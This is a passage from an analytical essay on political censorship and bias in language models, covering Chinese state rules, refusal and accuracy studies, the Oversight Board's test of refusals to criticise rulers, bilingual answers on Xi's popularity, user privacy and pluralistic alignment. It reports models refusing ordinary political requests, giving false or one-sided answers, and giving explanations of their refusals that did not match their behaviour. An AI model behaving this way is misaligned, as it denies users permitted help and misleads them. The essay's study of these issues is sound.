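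Experts have no consensus on whether a particular woman should trust her local police, so an assistant acting for her should behave as a delegate by default, while telling her about long-term consequences she may have missed, such as losing an insurance claim. Fulay and colleagues argue that a system that puts its own judgement first should be open about doing so. They also warn that widespread use of AI trustees could give the companies behind the models a great deal of power over decisions.

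### Models built under state rules

The Chinese government restricts what a chatbot may tell a distrustful user. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the required registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

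In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that the government has censored, along with 30 less sensitive topics. The researchers generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. The table shows results for questions in Chinese.

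| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan, 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot, 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM, 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The models differed much more clearly in how often they refused to answer than in accuracy, since BaiChuan and ChatGLM were wrong about as often as the GPT models. But if the accuracy figures count refusals in the total, BaiChuan's 8% error rate would mean that about a fifth of the answers it gave were wrong.

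Inaccurate answers can do more harm than refusals because users may not notice the errors. A Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Another answer about internet censorship omitted the blocking system and said the government manages the internet lawfully. Such answers are likely to mislead people who ask because they don't know the facts. The restrictions can also affect ordinary questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

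All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but refusal rates differed more between Chinese and American models than between the two languages. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models rate world leaders, the language of the question seemed to matter more than the model's origin. Language may therefore mainly affect how favourable an answer is, while origin may affect whether the model answers.

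State rules are a likely cause, because the gap was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive topics, where a general weakness in the Chinese models should also have appeared. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules, refused least. But it is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove what caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

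Chinese speakers abroad can also receive censored answers. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested and warns that information control aimed at people in China can reach the diaspora.

### American models that won't criticise some rulers

Models can also limit criticism of rulers where no law requires it. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, eight of them American. Its researchers asked in English, from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five places that punish political criticism, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five freer places.

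Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% of the others. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the first group and none of the second, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. The report's text and table are inconsistent about several other models, so its overall pattern is more reliable than its ranking of the models.

Some refusals cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although that law doesn't bind a user in Australia. Others cited a policy against criticising any world leader, but the same models wrote flyers attacking Donald Trump. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of its cause. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, compared with 47.5% of requests about the other free places. The models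 may have learned to treat anything related to China as sensitive.

The researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions. Models that answered were more likely to support governments that allow free speech, often citing democratic values. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, often explaining that protesting could be dangerous. This combination could help authoritarian rulers, even though it doesn't look like general deference to authority. Someone in Bangkok who asks for a protest flyer needs to know the risk of carrying it, but a model can explain that risk and still write the flyer, or at least ask where the person plans to use it.

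### One question in two languages

Suppose a user asks a language model how popular Xi Jinping is in China, once in English and once in Chinese. The English answer might put his support at about two-thirds and include a warning that Chinese polls are unreliable, while the Chinese answer might put warm support for him at more than nine in ten people.

The English figure matches the list experiment in the June 2020 survey, and the Chinese figure matches the direct answers. But readers of the two languages learn different things about the same public, and neither group learns why the figures differ.

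Waight and colleagues found differences of this kind in real models. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had models rate leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than three Western models did, and higher in simplified Chinese than in English. In one case, its written reasoning included a mention of avoiding comment on Xi's domestic policies, but its final answer expressed firm support for his leadership.

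In both languages, a good answer would give both figures, their date, and a sentence on why people might hide their views from a pollster. It would add that the list-experiment figure is uncertain and that opinion may have changed since 2020. The wording can differ, since a reader in China may need less background on Xi and more on how a list experiment works. The model needn't give its own opinion of Xi, because the user asked what other people think.

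An auditor should compare the numbers, the sources and the warnings separately, because two answers may give the same figure while only one mentions fear.

A company operating in China may not be legally able to give this answer. Briefly refusing and saying that the subject is restricted is better than giving an invented or one-sided figure, because the user then knows to look elsewhere. The Oversight Board recommends that companies tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has affected an answer, and identify the country and the rule.

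### When asking is dangerous

For some users, a record of their question is a greater risk than a bad answer. Chatbot companies usually store conversations for at least some time, and the authorities may be able to demand them or read them on a seized phone. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes ended a sensitive conversation and erased it from the user's history, but the company may have kept its own copy. Huang and colleagues note that many educated Chinese people reach foreign models through virtual private networks or unofficial copies of a service. Whoever runs an unofficial copy may be able to read everything a user types.

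A model can reduce the risk by not asking for details it doesn't need. It can explain Xi's popularity without asking what the user thinks of him, and help with a complaint about an official without the names of witnesses. It shouldn't save a user's political views for later conversations unless the user asks it to. Before drafting something that could lead to an arrest, it can briefly warn the user that the text may remain on the device and on the company's servers.

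A model that attached a warning to every political question might frighten people out of asking. It also can't reliably tell who is in danger from the language they use, since a person writing in Chinese may live in Toronto. The most important protections are up to the company, which decides how long it keeps conversations and whether it fights government demands for them.

### Synthetic opinion in place of asking people

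A government could also use a model to avoid hearing from its citizens. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether people would accept a new police power. It simulates 10,000 citizens, finds 70% support and announces that the public approves. No real person has had a chance to object, refuse to answer or raise a problem the ministry hadn't considered.

Under authoritarian rule, a model could also learn from state media that praise the police, and a ministry could then present the model's repetition of that praise as public opinion. The rulers could mislead themselves as well, because a model trained mostly on approved text may miss the anger that people hide.

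Companies face a similar temptation to ask simulated personas whether customers would accept a change. The personas may not include the people the change would affect most, just as people with no interest in politics were almost entirely missing from Suchecki and Florès's simulated Europeans.

Interviews can endanger people in repressive countries. Simulating their answers instead may spare them that risk, but it leaves the size of the error unknown. A government or company that publishes a simulated figure should label it as a model's estimate and report how many real people it asked, even if it asked none.

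### What a model should stand for

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to handle disagreement. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers in one reply, and a steerable one can adopt a particular perspective on request. For some questions, a developer could instead give the model fixed commitments to democracy and human rights.

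Mirroring the local public is correct when a model describes opinion. Using it to decide what the model should endorse lets censorship and fear help set the model's values, because both affect what people say in surveys. It would also give members of a minority answers based on the majority's opinion of them, which could happen in a democracy too. Defenders of mirroring can reply that an American company has no obvious right to tell Vietnamese or Saudi users what to value. They can add that many people under authoritarian rule sincerely support their governments, and that outsiders shouldn't dismiss those views as propaganda. But a model can report such support accurately, and explain the reasons for it, without sharing it.

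Presenting a range of views suits questions on which informed people disagree, such as how much power police should have. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a state could exclude the opposition, or a company could exclude views that are common outside its own circles. The approach also fails on factual questions. It would be better to correct the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist than to give it equal space.

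Adapting to the user respects people whose views differ from those of both the majority and the company. It is the best approach for choosing practical options, as in the burglary case. Its main danger is flattery, because a model that adapts its facts as well as its advice will confirm whatever the user already believes. The model may also misjudge the user's views. Models exaggerate the effect of single traits when they play personas, so one that infers a user's politics from a few clues could respond to a stereotype. Users should be able to state the perspective they want, and the evidence should stay the same whichever they choose.

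The Oversight Board argues for applying one standard everywhere. It cites Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek, receive and share information, and UN principles under which companies should look for ways to honour human rights when local law conflicts with them. On this view, a model that writes a limerick about King Charles should also write one about the king of Thailand.

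One objection is that human rights standards are less universal than they sound. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and Saudi Arabia has done neither. People also disagree about what democracy requires, so a broad commitment to it could become a preference for one country's institutions or one party's policies. Narrower commitments are easier to defend. The model would refuse to invent facts to protect a ruler, refuse to help officials identify and silence critics, and apply the same rules to requests about every government. It could do all of this without telling users to trust their own police or parliament.

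A more practical objection is that a government may ban a model that keeps these commitments. People there would then have only approved models, which may be worse than a foreign model with some subjects blocked. This is a reason to accept visible refusals where the law requires them, but it doesn't justify false answers or applying the same restrictions to users in other countries.
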